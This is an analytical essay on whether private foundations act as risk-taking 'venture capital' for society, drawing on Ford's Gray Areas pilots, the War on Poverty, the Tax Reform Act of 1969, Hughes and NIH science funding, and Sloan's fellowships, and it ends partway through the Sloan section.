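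Embree wrote about foundations for Harper's in *The business of giving away money* (1930). He returned to the subject there in 1949, soon after the Rosenwald Fund closed, with "Timid Billions: Are the foundations doing their job?" He complained that the large foundations had mostly given up pioneering and spread their money over safe, established causes.

Other insiders had similar worries. Frederick Keppel, president of the Carnegie Corporation, argued in 1939 that institutions tended to promote safe and mediocre people over difficult and brilliant ones, and he wanted more fellowships for individuals. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Operating Principles of the Larger Foundations* also describes how the corporation, on a college dean's advice, adopted a rule of setting aside a small part of its income each year for grants "without reference to consistency or precedent". It probably adopted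 the rule because its ordinary procedures produced too few unusual grants.

By 1965 Andrews, who ran a library of information on foundations, was describing a "new doctrine" that their money was partly venture capital. By his figures, the Carnegie Corporation spent $5.6 million in 1913, more than the federal government spent on education. In fiscal 1965 the government expected to spend about $1.7 billion on education, twice what all 15,000 American foundations gave to all causes. Foundations could no longer justify themselves by the amount they gave, so their defenders stressed the kind of work they could support.

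Foundations needed a defense because Congress had started to ask whether they were tax shelters. Two congressional committees asked the Treasury Department to investigate. The department (1965) found serious abuses at a minority of foundations, such as loans to donors, and proposed new rules to stop them. But it also wrote that private philanthropy could "experiment with new and untried ventures", dissent from prevailing views and act quickly. It considered these strengths enough to justify the tax exemptions and deductions. It added that foundations had a special advantage over other charities, whose budgets were mostly committed to existing programs. However, it admitted that nobody could judge precisely how far foundations had lived up to their potential.

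In 1969, with Congress about to pass a stricter law, John D. Rockefeller 3rd asked the businessman Peter Peterson to lead a commission on foundations. Peterson previewed its results in testimony that appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969). He told the senators that foundations could no longer claim to work where government was absent, because governments now outspent them almost everywhere except in religion and perhaps the arts. He thought they still had several advantages over government:

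- They could run an experiment in one town without pressure to repeat it in every congressional district.
- They could wait the five or more years it might take to learn whether an approach worked, and write off a failure.
- They could support causes that were controversial, such as birth control, or that mattered only to a minority, such as educational television in its early days.
- They could pay for independent studies of the government's own policies.

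The commission published its final report in 1970. Kaufold's *The Commission on Foundations and Private Philanthropy* quotes the commission's hope that successful innovations could "become the common property of the nation".

Some people already doubted that foundations had any special claim to innovation. *The American Way of Giving*, a 1966 press article, describes a federal arts official who had authority to pay for pilot projects and then ask private foundations to match the money or take over the projects. In this arrangement the government took the first risk, a role the doctrine gave to foundations.

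### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that runs through these statements has four steps:

1. Foundations answer to neither voters nor customers.
2. They can therefore bear failure and wait a long time for results.
3. Governments or companies will take up what works.
4. The public therefore gains enough from foundations to justify their tax privileges.

The political philosopher Rob Reich gives the most careful modern version of this argument in *Just Giving* (2018). Reich thinks large-scale giving is hard to reconcile with democracy, so foundations' lack of accountability needs a justification. He finds one in discovery, meaning that foundations can help a democracy find out which policies work. Companies look for profits within a few years, and elected officials want results before the next election, so both neglect experiments that might take decades to pay off. Foundations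 can run such experiments and show the results to the public, but voters and their representatives, or buyers in a market, decide whether to adopt the ideas tested.

The Treasury's officials thought the distinctive qualities of private philanthropy justified its privileges. In Reich's version, the justification is discovery, so a foundation that funds only familiar things has no claim to special treatment on that ground.

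The first step of the argument exaggerates how independent foundations are. Andrews noted that most foundations created since the 1940s had no large endowment and spent money as it came in. They depended on a living donor or a company. Endowed foundations still had to worry about Congress. In 1968 Alan Pifer, then president of the Carnegie Corporation, wrote that no American institution "possesses greater freedom than the foundation", according to the Capital Research Center's *Foundation Watch*. A year later Congress taxed foundations' investment income at 4 percent and tightened the rules on political work and on grants to groups without tax-exempt status.

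The second step has a more serious weakness, because freedom to take risks is not an incentive to take them. A venture capitalist who backs a successful company gets a share of the profits, which pays for the failures. A foundation's endowment yields the same income whether its grants are successful or dull. Peterson recognized part of this problem when he warned that the freedom he was defending also spared foundations the discipline that other institutions faced, including pressure to control costs and earn a good return on their investments.

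Foundation staff can have reasons to avoid risk. The journalist Taylor Branch, in *The Case Against Foundations*, describes officers who searched proposals for familiar and respectable names. Nobody would blame an officer if a well-known professor's project failed, but an officer who chose an unknown applicant had no list of credentials to point to if the applicant caused trouble. Two Ford Foundation officials told Branch that they judged each proposal by the balance between "payoff and trouble".

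Donors and officers may want to take risks for other reasons, such as curiosity, conviction or a wish to be remembered. Warren Weaver's biology program at the Rockefeller Foundation did not need a financial incentive. But these motives vary from person to person, and opinions differ about who is likely to have them. Treasury officials thought donors brought enthusiasm to a young foundation, but that this enthusiasm faded with time. Waldemar Nielsen, a former Ford Foundation official, thought donors' families were more often a bad influence. According to Navasky (1974), he believed they tended to treat the capital as private property and spend it on whims.

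The third step requires someone willing to take over a successful project. Governments did this for the agricultural research centers, but they can also adopt an idea too soon. Peterson reported that many observers blamed premature adoption for the troubles of Community Action, a federal antipoverty program that drew on foundation experiments. Reich's safeguard, public approval, is also weaker than it looks, because foundations still decide which ideas are tried and reach officials with supporting evidence.

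Even if the first three steps were true, the fourth would not follow, because they describe only what foundations can do and the public pays for what foundations actually do. Peterson pointed out that when a donor in the 70 percent tax bracket gave a dollar, the government lost 70 cents in tax. A defender of the tax privilege therefore has to show that a dollar of foundation spending does more good than 70 cents of public spending, or that donors would give much less without the deduction. The privilege also doesn't depend on risk, since a foundation that pays for hospital furniture gets the same exemption as one that pays for work on a disputed theory.

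Kingman Brewster, the president of Yale, made a version of the argument in 1969 that avoids some of these difficulties. He said that a new idea should have "more than one doorbell to ring". No single foundation has to be bold, as long as foundations differ from one another and from the government, so that an idea one funder rejects may appeal to another. But the argument fails if foundations all like the same things. Case saw this danger in 1963, when both Ford and Rockefeller had just revised their priorities, and warned other foundations against following fashion and all concentrating on one area.

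### Why one success in twenty can be enough

Two sensible funders might choose different projects. Suppose, for example, that each grant costs $1 million. A safe project always produces benefits worth $2 million. A risky project has a 5 percent chance of producing $100 million in benefits and otherwise produces nothing.

The expected benefit of the risky project is 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, two and a half times that of the safe one. Twenty safe grants would produce $40 million. Twenty risky grants would produce $100 million on average, with one success and nineteen failures. A funder who accepts that result will choose the risky projects.

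Suppose trustees or legislators judge a funder by its typical grant. The typical safe grant produces benefits worth twice the amount spent, while the typical risky grant produces nothing. An officer who has to defend each grant individually will therefore choose the safe projects, even though they do less good in total.

Patience and size also matter, because a funder can easily have bad luck for a long time:

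| Number of risky grants | Expected successes | Chance of no success at all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |

An agency that reviewed its officers after five grants each would find that most had no successes. Even after twenty grants, the safe funder would be ahead more than a third of the time. A large endowment helps a foundation reach its sixtieth grant, but only if its trustees don't give up first. A small foundation may never make sixty grants of this size.

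The example also shows that risk has no value in itself. If the chance of success were 1 percent, the expected benefit of a risky grant would fall to $1 million, half that of a safe one. Twenty such grants would still have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one famous success. A foundation that remembered only its successes could therefore think of itself as a pioneer while making grants that did less good, on average, than safe ones.

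### What the surveys of foundations found

Peterson's commission asked foundations whether they took risks. By October 1969 it had complete answers from 163 foundations, about half of its planned sample. In the previous three years, only 12 percent had made any grant they considered experimental or out of the ordinary. Less than 1 percent had supported a project that people considered controversial or particularly unpopular.

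The commission also asked about subjects that might cause controversy. Public policy studies received 1.9 percent of grant money, community organizing 1.8 percent, birth control 1.2 percent, and voter registration and education 0.2 percent. Together, the listed subjects received between 5 and 6 percent. Education and health received 61 percent of the money given in 1968.

Both of the main answers depended on how foundations judged their own work. Most people like to think of their work as original, so 12 percent may be too high. The figure for controversial projects may be too low, since foundations had a reason to look harmless while Congress was deciding how to tax them. Peterson used the figures to reassure the senators that the grants they disliked were a small part of the total. But such low figures also undermined the doctrine, since he had just told the senators that foundations were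 valuable because they could experiment and take on sensitive subjects.

Branch reports, also from the commission's work, that foundations considered 3 percent of their grants from 1966 to 1968 innovative and 0.1 percent controversial. These figures are compatible with the earlier answers because they are shares of grants rather than of foundations. A foundation needed only one experimental grant in three years to be among the 12 percent. Branch estimated that far fewer than 50 of the country's 22,000 foundations took part in innovative social projects of any kind.

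The commission's overall percentages mainly describe small foundations, which were by far the most numerous. Eighty-four percent of all foundations had no professional staff, but 93 percent of foundations with over $100 million had full-time professionals. The 26 largest held more than $10 billion, roughly half of all foundation assets by the lower estimates of the time. Most small foundations could therefore have been cautious while bolder foundations held most of the money.

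In *The Big Foundations* (1972), Nielsen studied 33 foundations with at least $100 million each. Victor Navasky, reviewing the book in 1974, summarized Nielsen's verdict on the vast majority of them with adjectives that included "noncreative", "unimaginative" and "arbitrary". But Nielsen rated the Ford Foundation highly. He still thought private philanthropy had "enormous unrealized potential" and wanted to give foundations a limited time to prove it. Navasky suspected that Nielsen's career at Ford had made him too hopeful.

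Navasky's best example was the Irvine Foundation in California, which described foundations as a way to use business profits "as risk capital for the general betterment of society". That year it gave $25,000 to furnish a floor of a children's hospital, $10,000 to a society for disabled people, $5,000 to a symphony association and $5,000 to help a boys' club build a gym. These may have been good gifts, but any local donor might have made them.

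Nielsen's study covers the group that matters most to the doctrine, but it relies on one man's judgment of many different programs. Navasky's list also mixes lack of imagination with sloppiness and misleading publicity, so it does not show how many of the 33 were too cautious.

Tax records offer evidence that does not depend on opinion. For *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024), Louis Shekhtman, Alexander Gates and Albert-László Barabási searched the tax forms of 685,397 nonprofit organizations and identified nearly a million grants to institutions involved in science and higher education. Funders tended to give to nearby institutions and to keep giving to those they had already supported.

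The local pattern is hard to explain if funders were searching the whole country for the most promising neglected ideas. It suggests that loyalty and personal contacts matter a great deal. Persistence is more ambiguous, because a foundation that supports the same university for ten years may be giving a difficult project time to succeed, as the doctrine recommends, or may be renewing grants out of habit. Tax forms contain too little detail about each project to distinguish the two. Many of the grants also paid for general university purposes rather than research, so the pattern may differ for research grants alone.

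### Howard Hughes investigators and federal grantees

The best-known study of risk-taking in science funding compares two ways of supporting biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which has a large endowment from the aviation magnate, employs scientists who stay in their own universities. It appoints them for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them change the direction of their research. If it ends an appointment, it continues some support while they look for other money. A standard NIH grant pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, and renewal depends heavily on results.

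The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso asked in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) whether the Hughes terms led to different research. They compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards in the same fields and relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of the Hughes group, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

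A Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. It also raised the number of flops by 35 percent. The economists defined a flop as a paper with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The subjects of the papers also changed in ways that suggested the scientists were exploring new topics.

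The economists saw the combination of more hits and more flops as a sign of greater risk-taking, but the numbers only partly support this. Flops grew about as fast as total output, so they made up about the same share of each scientist's work as before. The share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). The Hughes scientists seem to have had more big successes without failing more often per paper, which is better than the doctrine predicts. But scientists don't always publish their failures, so papers may be a poor record of them.

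Hughes also chose its investigators for their promise. The economists could match scientists on their publications and careers, but not on qualities that only the Hughes reviewers had noticed. The appointments also came with generous and secure budgets, so it is hard to separate the effect of patience from the effect of money. Hughes is legally a medical research organization, not a private foundation, and it employs the scientists it supports. Few foundations offer similar terms, so the study is better evidence of what patient funding can do than of how foundations usually behave.

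Advocates of private giving often draw a broader conclusion. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Power of Science Philanthropy* quotes the study alongside stories of scientists whom NIH had turned down. By Leroy Hood's account, his proposal for an automatic DNA sequencer got some of the worst scores NIH reviewers had ever given. The retailer Sol Price then gave him $200,000 a year for several years, and the machine was working by 1986. Earlier, the Commonwealth Fund knowingly made a "highly speculative" grant to George Papanicolaou, who used it to show that a simple smear test could detect cervical cancer.

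Such cases show that private donors sometimes do what the doctrine says they should, but not how often. A list of successes looks the same whether it came from 60 risky grants or 6,000, and failures rarely get written about. In the Roundtable's opening story, Harald Hess and Eric Betzig spent $50,000 of their own money, with no donor involved, to build a microscope that led to a Nobel Prize. Hughes hired them afterward.

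Conn and colleagues make the same claim about the whole American system, arguing that philanthropy makes research more tolerant of risk than government and business money alone would. They base this on more than thirty interviews, other people's research and their own experience. Many of the interviewees led universities, research institutes or foundations, and so had given or received philanthropic money. A direct test would compare the projects that private and federal funders chose from similar applicants, including those that failed.

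Government agencies can also copy the terms that seem to have worked for Hughes. Since 2004 NIH has offered the Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of support for unusually bold research. The program is small compared with the agency's ordinary grants, but it shows that a funder does not need an endowment to wait years for results.

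## Ford's pilot programs and the War on Poverty

In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation paid several American cities to try new ways of helping poor neighborhoods. These pilot programs were small trials meant to show a government what it could adopt at scale. In August 1964 Congress made a similar design part of the federal War on Poverty. The New Haven project, the model for the others, was then about two years old, and nobody knew whether it had reduced poverty.

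### The Gaither study

Edsel Ford, the president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Until 1950 it gave mostly to charities and schools in Michigan, according to its *Annual Report 1965*. Bequests from Edsel and his father Henry then made it the largest foundation in the world, with four times the assets of the Rockefeller Foundation.

Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, how to spend the foundation's money. The committee reported in 1949, and the trustees approved its advice unanimously. The five program areas it recommended were world peace, democracy, the economy, education and the study of human behavior, and did not include natural science or medicine.

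There is little evidence that the committee passed over these fields because others were funding them. Its members included a physicist and a physician, so it did not simply forget the fields. It argued that the most serious problems of the time arose from people's relations with one another rather than with nature, which is a reason to study society no matter who pays for physics. The summary in Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report* also begins with the problems facing humanity. According to the archival directory SNAC, the committee was to find areas where world problems were most serious and where the foundation could contribute most. The second criterion allowed the committee to consider what other funders were doing, but it does not show that their spending determined the committee's choice.

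The evidence is better on Ford's choice of fields. Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, reports that some Ford officers worried about how little federal money the social sciences received after World War II. They wanted Ford to make up the shortfall and to encourage government and industry to spend more.

Ford had never been a leading patron of science, so it did not move from science to social programs. The Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, had withdrawn from American biology as federal grants grew. Ford's largest gift to medicine came in 1955, as part of a half-billion-dollar gift that Time called the largest outlay by a private foundation in the history of philanthropy.

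Ford's first large venture in research was a behavioral sciences program, which spent about $24 million between 1951 and 1957. The psychologist Donald Marquis, who helped plan it, avoided the term "social science" partly because it reminded people of social reform and socialism. Ford's officers offered universities money they had not applied for, and some universities did not know how to use it. The University of California at Berkeley received $300,000 in 1950 and did not begin to spend it until 1958, after the trustees had closed the program. Within a few years, Ford was paying for social reform directly.

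### The Gray Areas projects

Ford's officers called the declining districts of large cities "gray areas". Paul Ylvisaker, who ran the foundation's public affairs program, took the lead in designing its work there. This work grew out of grants that Ford began making for inner-city schools in 1959. The staff soon decided that they could not improve the schools without also dealing with the neighborhoods around them.

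Collings-Wells's *From Community Action to Community Policing* lists five Gray Areas cities from 1960 on: Boston, Philadelphia, Oakland, New Haven and Washington. At the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal antipoverty agency, compiled a history that adds New York, Pittsburgh and a statewide program in North Carolina. The longer list probably includes related Ford grants. Philanthropy Roundtable puts Ford's spending in the first few years at over $200 million in today's dollars, or very roughly $20 million to $25 million at the time.

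In most of the cities, Ford gave the money to a new nonprofit corporation created to coordinate schools, welfare agencies and employment services. New Haven's was called Community Progress, Inc. Its nine-member board represented the mayor, the redevelopment agency, the board of education, the private social agencies, a citizens' group and Yale University.

The city was already replacing a third of its school buildings, and ten of the new schools were to serve as neighborhood centers, open in the evenings and all year. Each had a director who brought together health, welfare, legal and other services, and a staff that included community workers who could talk easily with residents and put them in touch with the agencies. In principle, a mother could find a job course, a doctor and a lawyer through her children's school.

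Ylvisaker called such arrangements "social inventions". His other examples included earlier schooling for poor children, work-study programs for dropouts, and advice services modeled on those agricultural colleges gave farmers. He admitted existing welfare councils might see the new corporations as an attack. He said Ford meant no malice, but that cities as then organized could not do the job.

The North Carolina Fund applied the same approach to a largely rural state. Governor Terry Sanford's administration announced a $14 million plan in the fall of 1963, and Ford supplied $7 million, according to the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, a newspaper index. Two local foundations built on the Reynolds tobacco fortune also contributed. The Fund was to last five years, so it could spend about $2.8 million a year. By its own estimate, about a third of the state's 4.6 million people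 were poor. With less than $2 a year for each of them, the Fund could demonstrate solutions, but others would have to pay for them.

### How the design reached Congress

A federal program developed alongside Ford's. In 1961 President Kennedy set up a committee on juvenile delinquency, whose staff relied on the sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin. In *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960), they had argued that poor teenagers wanted the same things as everyone else but had few legitimate ways to get them. If so, counseling individual offenders would not prevent others from taking their place, and reformers had to change the neighborhood. Cloward and Ohlin had helped design Mobilization for Youth, a project on Manhattan's Lower East Side that received money from Ford, the National Institute of Mental Health and Kennedy's committee.

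In October 1963 Kennedy allowed his chief economic adviser, Walter Heller, to assemble proposals for an attack on poverty. Heller and an assistant collected 58 ideas, mostly from two government departments. The day after Kennedy's assassination, Johnson told Heller to go ahead at full speed, but Heller still had only a list of ideas.

David Hackett led the delinquency committee's staff, and Richard Boone knew Ford's projects in detail. They suggested community action as the idea that could unify the program. William Cannon of the Budget Bureau then proposed ten demonstration areas, each with a federally financed development corporation. In one week in mid-December, community action went from a minor item to the center of the plan. Hackett and Boone also helped draft the section of the Economic Opportunity Act that created the Community Action Program.

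A program limited to ten areas would have been a second, larger pilot, but Johnson wanted national impact. The act he signed in August 1964 let communities throughout the country apply. Within a few years there were about a thousand local agencies. For fiscal 1969 the Office of Economic Opportunity requested $2.18 billion for all its programs, roughly a hundred times what Ford had spent on the Gray Areas projects.

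Ford's share of the credit for community action is disputed. The agency's history calls the delinquency committee "the seminal force" behind it. But that account draws heavily on chapters by officials who had worked on the program, including Sanford Kravitz, who had been on the committee's staff. It also says that the federal program incorporated nearly all of Ylvisaker's ideas. Ford and the committee used the same experts and, in New York, funded the same project, so nobody can divide the credit precisely. Ford's clearest contribution was a working example of a local corporation that coordinated services.

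The act also required "maximum feasible participation" by residents of the areas served. Collings-Wells considers involving poor residents the main innovation of the Gray Areas program, though he notes that their involvement varied in practice. They seem to have had little say in New Haven, where officials and established institutions dominated the board. Mobilization for Youth went further, and by 1963 it had stopped working through existing neighborhood groups and was recruiting poor people who belonged to none.

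### What the national program lost

Pilot programs are useful when a government waits for the results. A test of New Haven's project would have compared the city's residents with similar people elsewhere over several years, and no such results existed in 1964. Kravitz later described some of the delinquency committee's grants as outright failures and others as mixed successes. He thought the projects had been valuable because they drew attention to the poor and to the welfare agencies' failure to reach them. That may be true, but the attention they drew doesn't show whether their methods worked.

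New Haven was also an unusually favorable place for a trial. It had an energetic mayor, Richard Lee, and an experienced redevelopment staff, and it was building the new schools anyway. Officials would have learned little from a success there about cities with none of these advantages.

Federal money interrupted the experiment in North Carolina before it had properly started. George Esser, the Fund's director, describes what happened in *The Role of a State-Wide Foundation in the War on Poverty*. Communities in 66 of the state's 100 counties answered the Fund's first call with 51 proposals, few of them truly creative. The Fund chose eleven communities and intended to have them work with consultants on more realistic plans. Then Congress passed the Economic Opportunity Act, and the board decided that it could not in good conscience spend private money on experiments that the government would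 now pay for.

The board instead helped communities apply for federal grants. The North Carolina Fund Exhibits Project reports that these communities were among the first in the country to receive money because they had proposals ready. This helped the state draw federal money, but it meant giving up much of the trial. ANCHOR, a North Carolina history site, says that the experience of the "nascent" Fund helped shape the act. The Fund was less than a year old when Johnson sent the bill to Congress, so it could offer advice and a plan but hardly any results.

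Esser's early doubts show what Congress might have learned from a longer trial. Many of the poorest people were old, disabled or very young, and neither training nor better coordination of local services would give them an income. Others could complete a training course and find no job, or one that paid too little to lift a family out of poverty, and coordinating services could do little about that.

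Ford's leaders nevertheless treated adoption as a success. In its 1965 report, the foundation said that foundations could take satisfaction in growing federal support for preschool education and antipoverty programs. It also warned, in terms that applied to these programs, that government money often amplified existing methods and that society could end up worse off if those methods were ineffective. It recommended that foundations stay in such fields, test better models and pay for independent evaluations of government work. It ruled out picking "leftovers off the government table", and the trustees' policy since 1962 had been not to use Ford money merely to supplement public budgets.

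The politics also changed when the program became national. A Ford project usually needed the mayor's cooperation, but federal money could reach a community action agency without going through city hall. By the mid-1960s, organizers at Mobilization for Youth were coordinating rent strikes, boycotts and protests, and opponents accused the project of harboring communists and inciting riots. Elsewhere, residents used the new agencies to press complaints against local governments. Mayors, many of them Democrats whose support Johnson needed, objected that the federal government was funding their opponents. In 1967 Congress let local governments take control of the agencies, but most did not.

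### Two early critiques

Peter Marris and Martin Rein studied the Ford and delinquency committee projects and argued in *Dilemmas of Social Reform* (1967) that the projects had incompatible aims. To change a city's institutions, a project needed the support of the people who ran them, but it also had to be willing to oppose those people in order to represent the poor. An experiment required a fixed plan that stayed in place long enough for researchers to measure the effects, while good organizers changed their plans whenever circumstances changed. On this view, more time would have helped only a little, because the projects were poorly suited to producing the evidence a pilot is supposed to provide.

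Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped plan the War on Poverty as an assistant secretary of labor, harshly criticized its community action program in *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969). He thought officials had treated a theory about delinquency as established knowledge. They also disagreed about what community action meant. Paul Ylvisaker of the Ford Foundation wanted to organize a city's existing leaders, while others wanted to add new leaders, help the existing ones or confront them. Moynihan concluded that social scientists should focus on measuring the results of policies rather than designing them.

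His criticism of the haste is convincing, since the act turned an untested design into a national program. But the conflict with mayors does not prove that participation failed. If local agencies had neglected poor residents for years, some conflict was likely once those residents had a voice. Community action also gave many black and Hispanic organizers their first paid public positions, and some later won elections. Whether this counts as a benefit depends partly on whether the program was meant to deliver services or redistribute power, which the planners had left open.

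### What later studies measured

The conservative-leaning Philanthropy Roundtable argues that Ford's projects and the federal programs modeled on them had almost no good results. It points out that schooling and social conditions in the affected neighborhoods got worse over the next thirty years. But these neighborhoods also lost factory jobs and better-off residents, so the decline does not show what effect the programs had. The group also blames the programs for bulldozing city blocks, but a separate federal urban renewal program dating from 1949 did most of that.

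Economists have since found benefits from particular services that began under the Community Action Program. The disorderly rollout helped them do so, because some places received money years before similar places did and economists could compare the two.

Martha Bailey and Andrew Goodman-Bacon used this method in a 2015 study of community health centers. They found that the centers reduced death rates among people over 50 by about 2 percent in the counties that had them. Only some residents used the centers, so the effect on patients must have been much larger.

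Similar evidence supports Head Start, the preschool program. In 1965 federal officials helped the 300 poorest counties write applications. In a 2007 study, Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller compared counties just inside and just outside that group. Children in the counties that got help were less likely to die between the ages of five and nine from causes that Head Start's health services could have prevented. Bailey, Shuqiao Sun and Brenden Timpe later estimated that attending Head Start added 0.65 years of schooling and raised college completion by 39 percent, from a low starting level.

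These results are better evidence for the preschools and clinics than for the theory behind the Gray Areas projects. A clinic can save lives even if the corporation that sponsors it never gets the welfare department and the school board to work together. Nobody has a comparably good estimate of the effects of coordination or participation.

The overall fall in poverty also had other causes. Christopher Wimer and colleagues estimated that the share of Americans in poverty, measured by a fixed standard that includes taxes and benefits, fell from about 26 percent in 1967 to 16 percent in 2012. Without taxes and benefits, the share would hardly have changed. Most of the government's help came through Social Security, food stamps and tax credits, which owed little to Ford's pilots.

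Ford later tested programs more carefully. In 1974 it joined several federal agencies in creating the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation, which ran trials of job programs before the government decided whether to expand them. Its first large trial assigned applicants by lottery either to a year of supported work or to a comparison group. Congress had lacked this kind of comparison ten years earlier. The work helped mothers who had been on welfare for a long time but did little for young school dropouts.

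### Legal services and public television

Two other Ford efforts attracted public money in the same years. The federal government eventually funded each through a national corporation with its own board, and both arrangements outlasted the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress replaced in the mid-1970s.

Several of the urban projects placed lawyers in poor neighborhoods, where they handled evictions, debts and disputes over welfare payments. In 1963, within weeks of the New Haven office opening, one of its lawyers, Jean Cahn, defended a black man accused of raping a white woman, and Community Progress suspended the service. Cahn and her husband Edgar then argued that lawyers for the poor had to be independent of the agencies running antipoverty projects, since their clients might need to sue those agencies. The pilot lacked this independence, and the problem surfaced early enough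 for others to act on it.

The Office of Economic Opportunity started a national legal services program in 1965 with the support of the American Bar Association. Ford also supported legal aid through the profession's own organizations and through law schools, according to a Ford Foundation timeline. When legal aid lawyers sued state and local governments, they angered politicians much as community organizers had, but they had a respectable profession behind them. In 1974 Congress moved the program to an independent Legal Services Corporation and restricted its political work. President Reagan tried to abolish the corporation in 1981, and Congress banned its grantees from bringing class actions in 1996. The corporation survived with a smaller budget and narrower powers, and received $560 million in fiscal 2024.

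Ford had a much longer trial period in television. It began supporting educational programs in 1951 and helped build local stations and pay for programming over the next sixteen years. A commission financed by the Carnegie Corporation drew up the plan for federal support, and in 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Ford continued to make grants for about a decade after the federal money arrived, including some for the new children's series *Sesame Street*. By the late 1970s it had spent nearly $300 million on public broadcasting.

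By 1967 public television had stations, viewers and supporters across the country, while the Gray Areas projects had little more than a few offices and a theory. From the 1970s Congress approved public broadcasting's funding two years ahead, to make it harder for politicians to punish a station for a program. This worked for half a century, until July 2025, when Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting then announced that it would close.

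An independent board and an organized constituency seem to have helped both programs survive hostile administrations, though two cases cannot prove it. Community action also survived. A federal block grant has supported local agencies since 1981, and many of them still run services such as Head Start and heating assistance, though they have largely stopped confronting city hall.

### The backlash and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

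McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, became Ford's president in 1966 and made civil rights a priority. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. Most of the money went to moderate groups, above all the National Urban League. White segregationists still called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation did not control the company.

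Some of Ford's smaller grants caused the most trouble. In 1967 Ford gave $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, which used part of it to register voters in the city's black neighborhoods. A few months later, Cleveland elected Carl Stokes, the first black mayor of a major American city, and critics accused Ford of swinging the election. Bundy said afterward that the group had been responsible but had not foreseen the political consequences.

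In New York, Bundy led a panel that advised the mayor to give neighborhoods control over their schools, and Ford helped finance three experimental districts. In May 1968 the elected board of one of them, Ocean Hill–Brownsville in Brooklyn, ordered the transfer of 19 teachers and administrators. The resulting dispute became one of the worst racial conflicts in the city's recent history. The teachers' union, most of whose members were white, went on strike three times that fall, keeping about a million children out of school for weeks.

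Ford also gave about $131,000 in travel and study grants to eight aides of Senator Robert Kennedy after his assassination in June 1968. The foundation described the grants as educational, but many members of Congress thought the grants looked like severance pay for a rival's political staff, subsidized by the foundation's tax exemption.

Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, had been investigating foundations since 1961, mainly over tax avoidance and their control of businesses, and the Treasury had proposed reforms in 1965. Congress would therefore probably have acted eventually even without Ford's grants, but the grants gave members specific and memorable complaints. Bundy came to the House hearings in early 1969 with notes on nineteen controversial grants, and the questioners spent much of their time on Cleveland.

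The Tax Reform Act of 1969 set these rules for private foundations:

- **Tax:** A foundation had to pay 4 percent of its net investment income each year. Congress lowered the rate to 2 percent in 1978, and it has been 1.39 percent since 2020.
- **Payout:** A foundation had to distribute all its net income or a minimum percentage of its assets, whichever was higher. The minimum was to reach 6 percent, but Congress cut it to 5 percent in 1976.
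- **Lobbying:** Any money spent on influencing legislation was subject to a penalty tax, starting at 10 percent of the amount. Nonpartisan research and technical advice that a legislative committee requested in writing were exempt.
- **Voter registration:** Foundations could support only nonpartisan groups that worked in at least five states and did not confine themselves to one election.
- **Grants to individuals:** The tax authorities had to approve a foundation's selection procedure for travel and study grants in advance.

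The last two rules seem to be responses to the Cleveland grant and the grants to Kennedy's aides. The payout rule dealt with an older complaint, that donors received a tax deduction at once while the public might wait decades for the benefit. Before the rule, a foundation with $100 million in shares that paid $3 million in dividends could give away only the dividends. Under a 6 percent minimum, it had to give away $6 million, drawing down its capital if its investments did not grow fast enough.

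Ford had already begun to look for less contentious work in the cities. In 1970 it committed $30 million to a new Police Foundation, which tried to bring officers closer to the neighborhoods they patrolled. Collings-Wells sees this as community action carried over into law enforcement. Ford also spent nearly $31 million by 1976 on public interest law, including groups that sued on behalf of minorities, women and the environment. One reason was that the lobbying rule covered legislation but not lawsuits. Another, according to an internal evaluation, was that litigation tended to achieve more per dollar than community development, because one test case could affect many people.

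Pilot programs remained legal. Under the Treasury's later regulations, a foundation could share the cost of a program with a government and discuss it with officials, as long as it did not try to persuade them to take a position on specific legislation. Ford could still have paid for New Haven's schools and clinics and published the results, but it could not have lobbied Congress to copy the programs.

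## Sloan's strategy of filling gaps in fields governments already fund

Alfred Sloan set up the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1934, while he was running General Motors. At first it mainly supported education in economics, and it has funded science since the 1950s. It now gives about $90 million a year. According to *How the Sloan Foundation picks scientific winners* (von Hippel, 2025), the federal government typically spends about five hundred times as much on basic research. The foundation therefore looks for people, topics and tools that the large agencies have overlooked.

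### Fellowships for new professors

The Sloan Research Fellowships began in 1955 in physics, chemistry and mathematics, for young scientists whose short records counted against them with federal reviewers. Fellows received two years of funding to use as they thought best, so they could start on a topic before they had results to show a reviewer. In the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020), Adam Falk, Sloan's president from 2018 to 2025, said that favoring researchers with longer records can also cause agencies to miss whole new fields, where many researchers are early in their careers.

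A fellowship now provides $75,000 over two years. Sloan awarded 126 a year for most of the 2010s, and at today's amount that many would take about a tenth of its giving. According to the Sloan Foundation's *Sloan Research Fellowships*, candidates need a nomination from a department head or another senior researcher and must hold a tenure-track job, so scientists still looking for a faculty post are ineligible.

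The 6,396 past fellows have won 47 Nobel Prizes and 12 Nobel Memorial Prizes in economics. This suggests the selection committees are good at recognizing talent, but people whom senior colleagues consider future leaders would probably have done well without the money. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing fellows with nominees who narrowly missed a fellowship.

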